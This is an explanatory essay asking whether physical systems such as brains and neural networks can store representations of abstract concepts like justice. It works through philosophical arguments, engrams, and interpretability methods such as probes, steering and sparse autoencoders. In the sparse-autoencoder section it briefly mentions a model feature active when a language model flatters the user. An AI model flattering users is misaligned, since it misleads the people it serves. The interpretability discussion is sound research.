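# Can physical systems store representations of abstract concepts? The old objection and the evidence from neural networks

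## What does it mean for a physical system to store a concept?

Materialism about the mind is the view that thinking is an entirely physical process. An old objection is that abstract things such as justice and the square root of minus one can't be weighed or seen, from which some critics infer that no brain or computer could contain them. The usual reply is that a brain or computer contains representations of these things, much as a history book contains descriptions of battles rather than the battles themselves. Evaluating the two positions requires some terms, mostly from philosophy but also from neuroscience and computer science.

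### Abstract objects, concepts and propositions

An abstract object has no location in space and no causal powers. The number three is a standard example. Three apples can sit in a bowl or roll off a table, but the number can't. Another example is *i*, the square root of minus one. No number on the ordinary number line gives −1 when multiplied by itself, so *i* can't even be the count of a collection of apples. Justice, as a general idea rather than a particular trial or law, is a less clear-cut example.

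According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* (2001), there is still no standard account of what separates abstract from concrete things, although nearly everyone counts numbers (if they exist) as abstract and rocks as concrete. The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that numbers are neither material things nor ideas in the mind. If they were material, the laws of arithmetic would be generalisations from observation, like a table of melting points. If they were ideas, there might be one 17 in your mind and another in mine, and we would have no common subject to calculate about. But defining the abstract as "neither mental nor perceptible" fails, because it would make electrons abstract. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects* therefore treats the lack of location and causal power as the nearest thing to a standard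 test. Some cases still fit this test awkwardly. The Spanish Constitution of 1978 began to exist at a particular time, which is odd for something outside space and causation, and justice may turn out to be more like the constitution than like the number three.

The word "concept" causes more trouble because it has two established meanings. *The Ontology of Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2007) describes one dominant framework in which concepts are mental representations and another in which they are abstract objects. Cognitive scientists mostly follow the first. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares them to words on a page, which are physical things that carry meaning. Either meaning can settle the dispute by definition, since a materialist can readily place a mental representation in the brain, while an abstract object has no location at all. A fairer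 reading of "storing the concept of justice" is storing a representation that stands for justice, which leaves open what standing for something requires. Some theorists offer a test for having a concept, which Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, traces to the philosopher Gareth Evans. Under this test, a system that can represent a ruling as just and a law as old should also be able to represent the law as just and the ruling as old.

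A proposition is what a sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can assert or deny that three is prime, but not "three" by itself. On a common view, concepts are the parts of propositions. On a rival view, a proposition is the set of possible situations in which it is true.

A propositional attitude is a state such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. If one juror believes that the verdict was just and another doubts it, they have different attitudes to the same proposition. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason why this difference matters. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a machine, it might be representing an order to kill humans or an order not to, and a list of its active concepts would not show which.

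### Vehicles and contents, types and tokens

When someone writes the numeral "2" in blue ink, the mark on the paper is a vehicle, the physical thing that does the representing, and the number two is its content, the thing represented. They have almost no properties in common. The mark is blue, a centimetre tall and liable to fade, while the number is even and prime. Burning the paper destroys the mark but does not affect the number. Different vehicles can have the same content, as "2", "II" and "two" do. The same vehicle can also have different contents, since "10" stands for ten in decimal notation and two in binary.

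A written numeral has only derived content, meaning that it stands for a number because people follow a convention. Several competing theories address whether a firing pattern in a brain, or a list of numbers in a computer, can have content in some other way. All of them are compatible with the view that the vehicle, the physical thing that carries the content, is what has effects. When a shopper reads "2 lemons" on a list and picks up two, light from the ink reaches the shopper's eye and starts a chain of events in the shopper's brain, and the number two is not one of the causes.

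Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, find that researchers who study neural networks conflate the two notions, using "feature" sometimes for a state inside the network and sometimes for the thing in the input that the state responds to, such as a curve in a picture. A report that a model has "a justice feature" is ambiguous in the same way.

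Another distinction is between types and tokens. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced it with an example that Liebesman quotes in *Types and Tokens*. A page may have twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the". The single word is the type, and the twenty inscriptions are its tokens. Liebesman adds that *War and Peace* has been printed thousands of times, which is true of no single copy. The novel is a type, and a library that has the novel holds a token of it, made of paper and glue.

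A written "2" and a written "II" are tokens of different numeral types, but both stand for the number two, so the number is not the type of which they are tokens. Likewise, every copy of *War and Peace* is a token of the novel, while the novel describes Russia during the Napoleonic Wars. Thoughts have tokens too. Someone who thinks about three on Monday and again on Tuesday has had two token thoughts with the same content.

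### What storing requires

A system stores something when it has a lasting physical feature that past events or a designer produced and that later processes can use. Tree rings last, and past growing seasons produced them, but they don't meet the last condition for the tree itself. A forester can count them to estimate the tree's age, but as Martínez observes, nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. A pocket calculator meets the condition because it adds using physical features that its engineers built in, whereas a child has to learn to add.

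In neuroscience, the corresponding idea is the engram, the lasting physical change in a brain that is thought to carry a memory. Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026), in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, describe it as a trace without which the animal could not recall what it learned. They distinguish storage from encoding, which forms the trace, and from recall. The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word in 1904. *Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* lists his criteria for an engram, which must persist, be specific to what the animal learned, and be capable of reactivation, though it may lie dormant until then. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the trace consists of the strengths of connections between neurons, molecules inside the cells, or the wiring of whole groups of neurons, but the definition of storing does not depend on which of these is right.

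"Can use" could mean several things, which *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) separates. The signal that leaves the retina carries information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process it further before a simple readout could identify the object. So information can be present without being in a usable format. It can also be in a usable format, and relevant to what the system is doing, while nothing downstream uses it. Researchers disagree about which of these states should be called representations.

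A system can also store knowledge without keeping a separate item for everything it can come up with. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the usual explanation, that a mind holds one explicit representation and can quickly derive the others from it. Knowledge of numbers must largely work this way, since most adults can add 245 and 382 but hardly anyone has memorised the sum. Having the concept of three may therefore consist partly of having procedures for deriving such facts.

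At any moment, people are not thinking about most of what they know. A sleeping judge still believes that bribery is unjust. Philosophers call this a dispositional belief, meaning that the judge would use it if the occasion arose, and they call it occurrent while the judge is thinking it. On the simplest account, a dispositional belief is a stored representation, and an occurrent belief is the same representation in use.

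### Neural networks

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a corresponding weight, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing negative totals with zero. With this rule, if a unit with weights 2 and −4 receives 3 and 1, the total is 6 − 4 = 2, and it passes on 2. If it receives 1 and 3, the total is 2 − 12 = −10, and it passes on 0. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

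A training program sets the weights of a large network automatically. It runs the network on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the desired output is the text that comes next. After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, but the activations, which are the numbers the units produce, change with each input.

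This roughly matches the two kinds of belief. Chalmers places dispositional attitudes in the weights and occurrent ones in the activations. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, draw a similar line between what a model has learned, which its weights reflect, and temporary patterns that normally vanish after use. But the match is imperfect. If a user mentions early in a conversation that a contract was unfair, the model can draw on that remark many paragraphs later without any change to its weights, because it keeps some of the numbers it computed while reading the remark. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls this "activation memory". It lasts about as long as the conversation, so "lasting" has to be a matter of degree.

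The activations of one layer form a list, and a list of numbers fixes a point in space. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper; the main internal list in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that the company Anthropic released in 2024, has more than 10,000 numbers for each piece of text, by Chalmers's estimate. A toy layer with two units is enough to show what a direction in such a space is. Suppose four sentences produce these invented activations:

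| Topic of the sentence | First unit | Second unit | First minus second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Fairness | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Weather | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Weather | 4 | 5 | −1 |

Subtracting the second unit's value from the first's separates fairness from weather perfectly, though no cut-off on either unit alone does. On a plot of the two units, the fairness points lie further along the direction (1, −1), which is one step right and one step down. Much current research assumes that networks encode concepts as directions like this, spread over many units.

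### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a network's activations. A probe trained on the four labelled sentences above could learn to subtract the second number from the first and output "fairness" whenever the result is positive. Its success would show that the information is present in an easily readable form, which is Baker and colleagues' usable format, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

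Researchers can test for that by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations in the middle of a computation and observing how the output changes. Adding (1, −1) to the activations for the second weather sentence changes them from (4, 5) to (5, 4), the same values that one of the fairness sentences produced. If the model then starts writing about fairness, its later layers evidently respond to that direction. Salehjahromi and colleagues caution that a strong steering effect may mark one important step in a process spread across the network, and doesn't necessarily show where the network stores a fact.

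Unlike both of these methods, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained to turn each list of activations into a much longer list of almost all zeros and to rebuild the original from it. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each entry, or feature, in the long list and try to name it.

The list has to be longer because a network seems to encode more features than it has units, using directions that overlap. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) presents this idea as the superposition hypothesis. For example, three features could be represented in two dimensions by equally spaced arrows of length one: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.74) are twice the second arrow, so an autoencoder could record them as (0, 2, 0). Two numbers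 can therefore encode three features, provided that few are active together. If all three are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel, and the activations are the same as when all three are off.

Probes are still useful alongside sparse autoencoders, whose features did not consistently beat simple linear methods at reading out known properties in evaluations cited by *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026). Chalmers also raises a conceptual problem about a feature that researchers labelled "sycophancy", which is active when the model flatters the user. A person can flatter without thinking about flattery, or even having the concept, and a model might do the same. Similarly, a feature that is active whenever a model treats someone unfairly need not represent justice.

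### Existence, representation and understanding

Arguments about whether matter can represent justice or the number three often confuse separate questions. One is whether abstract objects exist. Platonists, in the modern sense, say they do, and nominalists say they don't. The answer does not decide whether a brain can represent numbers, because people also represent things that don't exist, such as unicorns and tree spirits. Martínez argues that any theory of representation must allow for this. A nominalist can therefore accept that brain states represent the number three. A platonist can accept it too, and can be a materialist about minds while holding that numbers are not made of matter. But this platonist has to explain how a physical creature learns about something that never affects it, a problem the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pressed in 1973.

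Whether matter can represent an abstract object is a question about what gives physical states their content, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that numbers exist. Representing something is also different from understanding it. Chalmers would say that a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees, in a thin sense of "represents" that requires no mind, but few people would say that the thermostat understands heat. In that thin sense, a network could represent justice without grasping what justice is. A critic who thinks that representing justice requires understanding it will reject the thin sense and want more evidence than a successful probe.

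## Why do some people say that justice cannot be stored in matter?

In December 2014 Michael Egnor, a neurosurgeon at Stony Brook University, wrote a post about recalling a grandmother's face for the website of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Cleary's Viewpoint (2021) quotes it at length. Egnor defines memory as retained knowledge, and knowledge as the set of true propositions. He says propositions aren't physical things, so he can't see how knowledge could be "stored". If a neuroscientist answers that the brain stores an engram encoding the face, he replies that an electrochemical gradient doesn't look like a grandmother. He finds it even harder to see how the brain could store a concept such as her justice or mercy. "How many dendrites and axons for mercy?" he asks, referring to the branches through which neurons receive and send signals.

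Some philosophers had already attacked the idea of memory traces on other grounds. Norman Malcolm, a follower of Ludwig Wittgenstein, argued in 1977 that we can explain remembering without supposing that a trace exists. In *Commentary on False Memory Syndrome*, Stephen Braude, a philosopher who also studies the paranormal, cites Malcolm on the "fatal confusions" of trace theory. Braude told Tsakiris (2016), in *Dr. Stephen Braude*, that the whole idea of storage is a mistake because it treats memories as objects. More recently, Trumbull has argued in *Memory is not stored in the brain* that storage is only a metaphor, and that neuroscientists have come to take it literally.

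Egnor and Braude accept that people need a working brain to remember, and deny only that the brain is sufficient. Many of their opponents point out that brain damage destroys memories, but this alone doesn't refute their position. They make several separate arguments, some much better than others.

### The category argument

1. A brain can store only physical things.
2. Justice is not a physical thing.
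3. Therefore a brain cannot store justice.

Egnor illustrates this well in Mind Matters' *Why Can’t Our Memories Be “Stored” in the Brain?*. If he deleted every "4" from his hard drive, he would change the state of some electrons without changing the number 4. That is true, but the drive contained instances of the numeral, and deleting them would make a spreadsheet on it give wrong totals.

So the first premise is plausible only if storing something means containing the thing itself, and materialists don't claim that a brain contains justice itself. If storing something only requires keeping a physical state that carries it, as a library stores *War and Peace* by keeping a copy, the premise is false.

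Denyse O'Leary, who wrote a book with Egnor, uses a song to make the same argument in the Mind Matters article *Why Memories Cannot Really Be “Stored” Anywhere*. A pianist plays "Four Strong Winds", a Canadian folk song from 1961, and walks away. The song isn't in the piano, and no single recording or sheet of music is the song. But O'Leary grants that the song would be lost if every record of it disappeared and everyone who remembered it died. We would expect this if songs survive through the physical things that carry them, including brains.

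A related argument concludes that part of the mind is not physical, because some concepts are not physical and all concepts are in the mind. One commenter on Malcolm Pollack's *Spot the error* (2023) replies by distinguishing the act of conceiving from what someone conceives. On this view, only Pollack's particular thought about right triangles is in his mind, and a materialist can ask why that thought shouldn't be a complex brain state.

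The neurologist Steven Novella answered Egnor within the month in The NESS's *Neurosurgeon Thinks the Brain Doesn’t Store Memories* (2014). He defines memory as stored information, which a brain holds in the number, pattern and strength of its connections, much as a CD holds music in its pits. In a second reply, The NESS's *Egnor Doubles Down on Incoherent Nonsense* (2014), he rightly accuses Egnor of circular reasoning, since calling a memory a "psychological thing" and therefore non-physical assumes what Egnor is trying to prove. Novella also quotes a follow-up post in which Egnor concedes that nobody doubts that the brain can store representations, or at least things that seem like them, which leaves very little for the category argument to establish.

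But Novella's definition is also incomplete. The pits on a CD have only derived content, and calling a pattern of neural connections "information" doesn't explain what makes it information about justice.

### Does remembering need a trace?

Egnor instead describes a memory as a retained ability. Someone who remembers how to play chess can still play it, and Egnor thinks asking where that ability is makes no more sense than keeping dreams in a back pocket. But abilities usually have a physical basis. A piano retains the ability to sound middle C because its strings stay taut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Memory* similarly answers philosophers who deny that retention requires storage by saying that there is nothing mysterious about lasting causal processes that underlie an ability to remember.

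Malcolm makes a more careful argument, which De Brigard (2020) reconstructs in *The explanatory indispensability of memory traces*. Suppose you tell a friend that a boat capsized last week, and that you know because you saw it. The word "because" is causal, but it doesn't commit you to any process inside you between the accident and the conversation. Malcolm thought that theorists infer such a process only because they dislike the idea of a cause that acts across a gap in time. He held that an explanation with the gap is just as good.

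De Brigard replies by adding a second witness. You and Mary stood side by side and watched the boat capsize, and your eyesight is equally good, but a week later only you remember it. The accident can't explain the difference, because both of you saw it. Perhaps Mary wasn't paying attention, or someone gave her a drug that causes amnesia, or she later suffered damage to her temporal lobes. Each explanation refers to something that happened in her and not in you between the event and the recall. De Brigard compares this to a case where two people swallow cyanide and only one dies. "He took cyanide" explains the death, but it doesn't explain why he died when the other person survived.

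This is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof, but it seems to deserve more weight than Malcolm's appeal to how people ordinarily talk.

Trumbull objects that neuroscientists can only correlate brain activity with reports of remembering. Footprints correlate with walking, she argues, but nobody thinks they store it. Nor does a piano store a sonata. She is right that correlation alone wouldn't be enough to show storage. But a player piano does store a piece of music, in the holes of a paper roll. We can test this by punching a new hole and listening for the wrong note, whereas changing a footprint does nothing to the walk that made it. Experiments on engrams are like the player-piano test, because researchers alter cells and look for a change in what the animal recalls.

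Trumbull proposes that time, not space, contains memory. In a comment below the essay, a reader asks how this explains why some people recall the distant past in great detail and others only vaguely, which is the same problem as De Brigard's two witnesses.

### The finitude argument

1. A brain has finitely many possible states.
2. There is no limit to the numbers that a person can think of.
3. If every thought were a brain state, there would be a limit.
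4. Therefore some thoughts are not brain states.

In Mind Matters' *Human Mind*, Egnor contrasts thinking with seeing. His retina has about 96 million light-sensitive cells, which limits how much detail he can see. But he can think of 7 octillion, twice that, or an octillion times 7 octillion, and he finds no limit to how large a number he can think of.

His last example also shows how a finite brain could think of a huge number. "An octillion times 7 octillion" is five words long and stands for 7 × 10⁵⁴. Thinking of that number takes a few familiar parts and a way of combining them, rather than 7 × 10⁵⁴ separate parts.

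A finite rule can generate a numeral for every whole number, starting from 0. If a numeral's last digit is below 9, the rule raises it by one and stops. If the digit is 9, the rule changes it to 0 and repeats the procedure on the digit to its left, writing a 1 if there is no digit there. For example, it turns 1299 into 1300 and 99 into 100. The rule applies to every numeral, so it can keep generating new ones without end.

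A machine or a person following this rule would eventually run out of memory or time. Someone who thought of a new number every second for a century would get through about three billion. The second premise is therefore true only in the sense that the rule has no last output, which is also true when a machine follows it. If the premise means that a person can actually have infinitely many different thoughts, Egnor gives no evidence for it.

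Finite brains also have a great many possible states. Novella cites an estimate that the brain can store 2.5 petabytes, or 2 × 10¹⁶ bits. The estimate is rough, but if it is anywhere near correct, the number of possible states has about six quadrillion decimal digits.

The argument fails, but a critic can still ask what makes a finite device follow this rule rather than another that gives the same results in every case the device ever reaches.

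### The retrieval regress

1. To recall something, a brain must first locate its engram.
2. To locate an engram, the brain must remember where it is.
3. That memory is another engram, which the brain must also locate first.
4. Therefore recall can never begin.

Egnor calls the extra item the "Nana engram location memory", and its own location would need a further memory, and so on forever. Novella points out that if this were right, computers couldn't work either. A computer does use addresses, but an address is a pattern of voltages, and the wiring connects each pattern to one row of memory cells, so the computer needs no further memory to find the row.

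Brains probably don't use addresses. Novella's main reply is that the brain stores memories as overlapping patterns of connections, so one memory leads to another by association. The regress is most persuasive against an older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the 17th-century natural philosopher Robert Hooke. Hooke thought that ideas were small material bodies laid out on coils in the brain, and that something had to fetch each one from its place.

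A network of four units is enough to show how recall can work without fetching. Each unit has the value 1 or −1, and the network has to store the pattern x = (1, −1, 1, −1). It does this by making the weight between any two units i and j equal to the product xᵢxⱼ. The weight is 1 if the pattern gives the two units the same value and −1 if it gives them opposite values. No unit is connected to itself. The network is then given (1, 1, 1, −1), a damaged version of the pattern in which the second value is wrong. Each unit computes the weighted sum of the other units' values and takes the sign of the total as its new value.

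| Unit | Weights from units 1 to 4 | Sum for the cue (1, 1, 1, −1) | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, −1, 1, −1 | 0 − 1 + 1 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1, 0, −1, 1 | −1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −3 | −1 |
| 3 | 1, −1, 0, −1 | 1 − 1 + 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1, 1, −1, 0 | −1 + 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 | −1 |

The new values are (1, −1, 1, −1), which is the stored pattern. The network recovered the whole pattern from part of it without looking up an address, roughly as a smell can remind someone of a kitchen. This works because each unit's sum has the correct sign whenever most of the other three units are correct.

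The same weights can also hold a second pattern, y = (1, 1, −1, −1), if we add its products to those of x. Both patterns then stay unchanged when presented. The weight between units 1 and 4 is now −2 and helps store both patterns, so x has no separate location in the network. With only four units, the network can no longer repair the damaged cue once it holds two patterns. Larger networks can hold more patterns before they lose this ability.

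None of this shows that brains work in the same way. But Egnor claims that physical retrieval is impossible in principle, and a single counterexample refutes that.

Philosophers have a subtler version of the regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out as a dilemma. If the person remembering picks out the right trace, they must already have the memory that the trace was supposed to explain. If nothing checks the trace, there is no guarantee that it gives access to the past. The sensible course is to accept the second option. Nothing checks the four-unit network, and it makes mistakes, as human memory does. With only x stored, a cue with three wrong values brings back the exact opposite of x.

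### The likeness argument

1. A physical state can represent something only by resembling it.
2. No physical state resembles justice.
3. Therefore no physical state can represent justice.

Egnor (2018), in *The Representation Problem and the Immateriality of the Mind*, accepts that a brain might represent his cat Tabby. The visual cortex contains a map of the visual field, so the active neurons could form a kind of image. But justice has no shape, so such a map would have nothing to copy.

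The philosopher Edward Feser argues in Mind Matters' *A simple triangle can disprove materialism* (2019) that matter cannot hold a concept because anything material is particular. He says that even if people's neurons fired in the shape of a triangle whenever they thought about triangles, that shape would still be one individual triangle, perhaps greyish and without a right angle, whereas the concept covers every triangle there is or could be.

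The square root of minus one, *i*, is a harder case than justice or the number three. Justice has instances, such as the acquittal of an innocent person, and any three apples are an instance of three. But as *Imaginary Numbers* remarks, you can count 5 cows but not 5*i* cows. A critic could argue that a brain has no *i* to copy and no examples to generalise from. A questioner on AskPhilosophers has a similar worry about whether anyone can grasp *i*, but extends it to 532,740,029, since nobody can picture that many objects either.

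The first premise is false as it stands, since the numeral "2" doesn't resemble the number. A critic can restrict the premise to states whose content isn't derived. But Egnor's own example of the chiliagon, a polygon with a thousand sides, gives a reason to doubt even the restricted premise. People can easily understand a chiliagon but can't picture it clearly. If understanding a chiliagon doesn't require a picture, it is hard to see why a brain would need one to represent it. Similarly, someone who knows that *i* × *i* = −1 can work out that (1 + *i*)(1 − *i*) = 2 without picturing anything.

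The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes first-order resemblance, where two things share a physical property, from second-order resemblance, where the relations among one set of things match the relations among another. For example, taller columns in a thermometer correspond to higher temperatures, though a column's height doesn't resemble heat. Similarly, a brain's states for a rigged trial and for stolen wages could be more similar to each other than either is to its state for a sunny day, without any of them looking like injustice.

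A particular triangle, like the one in Feser's example, can be used to reason about all triangles. A teacher draws one on the board and proves that its angles add up to 180 degrees. The proof covers all triangles because no step depends on the size or colour of the one drawn. George Berkeley made this point in 1710, and it applies to firing patterns as well as chalk. Feser could answer that the teacher already understands triangles in general and uses the drawing accordingly. That is a better objection, but it shifts the question from likeness to what gives a physical state its meaning when there is no teacher inside the head to use it.

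### What makes a trace about justice?

Egnor raised this objection in a post that the biologist Jerry Coyne quotes in *So you don't think people believe in dualistic free will?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015). If the engram for "Good" were a clump of protein two millimetres from the tip of the hippocampus, Egnor argued, nothing about that protein in that place would mean "good", so the brain would need another engram to decode it, and another to decode that one. Coyne objects that the same reasoning would rule out an engram for an apple. He is right, and it would also rule out an engram for Tabby, which Egnor was later willing to allow.

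The regress begins only if every meaningful state needs another state to interpret it. An immaterial mind would then face the same regress, because its ideas would need interpreting too. If immaterial ideas can mean something without an interpreter, the critic has to explain why physical states can't.

Egnor also argues that a brain state representing his thought about justice would presuppose the thought, and so couldn't explain it. But the brain state in his cat example represents the cat, not his thought about it. A materialist will say that the brain state in the justice case likewise represents justice itself, and that having this state active is the thought. Egnor adds that whatever a representation maps must physically exist, but people can represent unicorns, which don't exist.

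Braude's argument is harder to answer. Tallis, in *The Elusiveness of Memory*, applies it to the memory of a friend's smile. To recognise a brain pattern as a trace of that smile, you would already have to remember the smile. This part fails for the same reason as the retrieval regress: a brain can use a trace without recognising it. But Braude also argues that a thing's structure never determines what it represents. A red square can represent a brown square if shape is what matters, but not if colour is. Any two things are alike in some respects, so something other than likeness has to determine which respects count.

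The four-unit network supports his claim. The pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) could stand for a just verdict, for four squares of a chessboard, or for nothing, and the network would restore it equally well in each case. Some philosophers of memory take the last possibility seriously. In *Memory without content?*, Michaelian and Sant’Anna discuss radical enactivism, a view on which the brain contains memory traces that have no content.

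A critic of materialism can therefore give up every claim about categories, infinity and lost engrams, accept that a brain keeps a lasting physical state and can reactivate it when needed, and still reasonably ask what makes that state about justice. Neither Novella's account of overlapping connections nor the network's arithmetic explains this.

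## Does it help to say that only representations are stored?

A mechanical odometer has a row of wheels with ten digits on each, and gears that move a wheel forward one digit whenever the wheel to its right completes a turn. After 40,000 miles, the car stores only the position of these wheels, not the number 40,000 itself. Similarly, materialists usually say that a brain stores a physical token that represents a number or a proposition, not the number or proposition itself.

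This answers the category argument, which works only if storing something means containing it. It also answers Egnor's question about how many dendrites mercy needs. The number would be a fact about the representation rather than about mercy, just as the number of letters is a fact about the word, which has five in English and eleven in French ("miséricorde"). Materialists can even accept Wittgenstein's remark, quoted by De Brigard, that whatever an event leaves behind in the organism "isn't the memory". The event leaves a trace, which the person later uses to remember.

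The NESS quotes a concession in which Egnor comes close to accepting this. He gives proteins, dendritic arrays and electrochemical gradients as examples of things that "seem like representations". The remaining disagreement is whether they really represent anything or only seem to. The odometer doesn't help settle it, because its wheels, like a written numeral, have only derived content.

### Field's problem

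Suppose a juror called Ana believes that the verdict was just. The verb "believes" seems to relate Ana to something, as "kicks" relates a player to a ball. But what Ana believes is a proposition, which has no location and no effects. In 1978 the American philosopher Hartry Field argued that this is a problem for materialists. If belief is a relation between people and propositions, a materialist has to show that the relation is not "irreducibly mental" (quoted in Moran 1996, *Brentano's Thesis*). Field thought that the 19th-century philosopher Franz Brentano had raised this problem and rejected materialism because of it. Moran replies that Brentano held neither that materialism is false nor that thinking relates people to propositions, but this does not affect the problem itself.

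Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy between Numbers and Propositions*, explains why the relation is puzzling. Ana defends a verdict over dinner because she believes it was just. If she had believed it was unjust, she would have complained about it instead. Her behavior therefore seems to depend on which proposition she believes, although propositions can't cause anything.

Field's solution was to split the relation in two. Ana believes that the verdict was just if there is a sentence S such that:

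1. Ana believes* S, and
2. S means that the verdict was just.

Here S is an inner sentence, a physical structure in Ana's brain. To believe* S is to have S stored in a way that guides her reasoning and actions as beliefs do. The inner sentence causes these effects, and propositions play no causal role. A scientist could in principle describe the process without mentioning propositions, just as an engineer can describe how a calculator processes a string of bits without mentioning numbers.

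That leaves the question of what S means. Field wanted to say what each inner word refers to and then work out when the whole sentence is true. If one inner word refers to the verdict and another applies to things that are just, the sentence combining them is true exactly when the verdict was just. The hard part is explaining what makes an inner word apply to things that are just.

The best-known theory of this kind is the American philosopher Jerry Fodor's language of thought hypothesis. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) quotes him as saying that whenever someone believes that P, a mental representation that means that P is "in one's belief box". The box is a way of using a representation, not a place in the brain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on mental representation, one person believes that Elvis is dead, another wants him to be dead and a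 third fears that he is. All three have the same representation but use it differently.

Fodor thought of reasoning as a physical process that operates on the shapes of inner sentences. For example, a machine could store one string of the form "if p then q" and another of the form "p". If the second string matches the part of the first between "if" and "then", the machine writes down whatever follows "then". The machine doesn't need access to what the strings mean, but if the two stored sentences are true, the new one will be too.

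Some computer programs fit Fodor's hypothesis literally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, programs that are built around a language model and keep records in ordinary sentences. If an agent's memory contains "The meeting has moved to Friday", that sentence can cause it to plan for Friday. *AI Wellbeing* concludes that the agent's language of thought is English. A critic can reply that English sentences already have meanings because people speak English, so the example shows how a stored sentence can guide behaviour but not how an inner sentence could get its meaning.

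It is doubtful that human brains contain anything so much like a written text. In *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, Crane (2015) sees no reason to believe that a language of thought exists, and quotes the philosopher Frances Egan, who finds little empirical support for it. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) distinguishes theories modelled on computer code from a weaker claim, which it traces to William of Ockham in 1323, that some mental states represent things in a language-like way.

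Field's division can also work without inner sentences. Chalmers points out that a mouse's map-like representation of places can be true or false even though it isn't structured like a sentence. A theorist can still ask separately how the mouse uses the map and what makes it a map of those places.

### Are propositions like degrees on a thermometer?

Another response to Field's problem is to deny that belief is really a relation to a proposition. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several philosophers, including Paul Churchland and Field himself, compared reports of beliefs to measurements. Robert Matthews later developed the idea and outlines it in *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011). On this view, "believes that it's sunny outside" works much like "has a temperature of 20 degrees".

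Saying that a cup of tea is at 20 degrees Celsius seems to relate the tea to the number 20, but the number is only a label that people use to pick out a physical property, the tea's temperature. The same temperature is 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number does anything to the tea. Similarly, "that the verdict was just" would be a label that picks out one of the many states Ana could be in. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, quotes a formulation on which a belief report specifies a psychological state by its location in a "measurement space".

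The labels are useful because relations among them match relations among the things they label. For example, 30 is greater than 20, and tea at 30 degrees will warm tea at 20 degrees if you mix them. Propositions are also related to one another. In Crane's example, the proposition that Scotland should be an independent country entails that some countries should be independent. We can therefore expect someone who believes the first proposition to believe the second. People don't believe everything that follows from their beliefs, so the match is only approximate.

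However, the labels can have properties that the things they label don't. In Celsius, 40 is twice 20, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 104 and 68, so we can't conclude that the hotter tea has twice as much of anything. Likewise, the proposition that the verdict was just may have a part for the verdict and a part for justice, but it doesn't follow that Ana's brain state has two corresponding parts. Crane cites Robert Cummins's comparison with a newspaper editorial, which can express a point of view that none of its sentences states.

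A problem with this flexibility, Green (1999) argues in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, is that if propositions are only artefacts of the way we describe people, the difference between believing and desiring may be an artefact too. That would be much harder to accept, since someone who believes there is no beer behaves very differently from someone who wants there to be none.

Crane (1990) raises a different objection: propositions have nothing like a unit of measurement. A bag of sugar weighs 1 kilogram or 2.2 pounds, and both numbers are correct. The nearest equivalent for beliefs is the choice of a language. An English speaker can report Alf's belief with "snow is white" and a French speaker with "la neige est blanche", but both sentences express the same proposition. If we relate Alf to a different proposition, such as that grass is green, we attribute a different belief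 to him. Crane compares this to being someone's son, which is a relation to a particular person and doesn't depend on a choice of units. Belief seems more like that relation than like having a temperature.

Joseph Melia replied that we do sometimes have a choice of propositions. Some philosophers think a proposition is an ordered list of the things it is about. The proposition that Romeo loves Juliet could then be the list (Romeo, loves, Juliet) or (loves, Romeo, Juliet). These are different abstract objects, and choosing between them is arbitrary. Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, accepts this but points out that the two lists do the same job, because both represent Romeo as loving Juliet. The numbers 20 and 68 do different jobs in arithmetic, yet both can label the same temperature, whereas no belief stays the same when we replace its proposition with one that does a different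 job.

The objection seems right if each belief has exactly one proposition as its content, but Crane's own later work casts doubt on that assumption. In 2015 he treated propositions as models of people's states of mind, as the solar system once served as a model of the atom. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" doesn't understand the word "doctor" as adults do. The proposition that her father is a doctor roughly describes part of her outlook, and other propositions might describe other parts. Crane still says that belief relates people to propositions, but now regards this as a harmless consequence of how we describe people's beliefs. He also insists that there are real facts about what people believe, just as there are about atoms.

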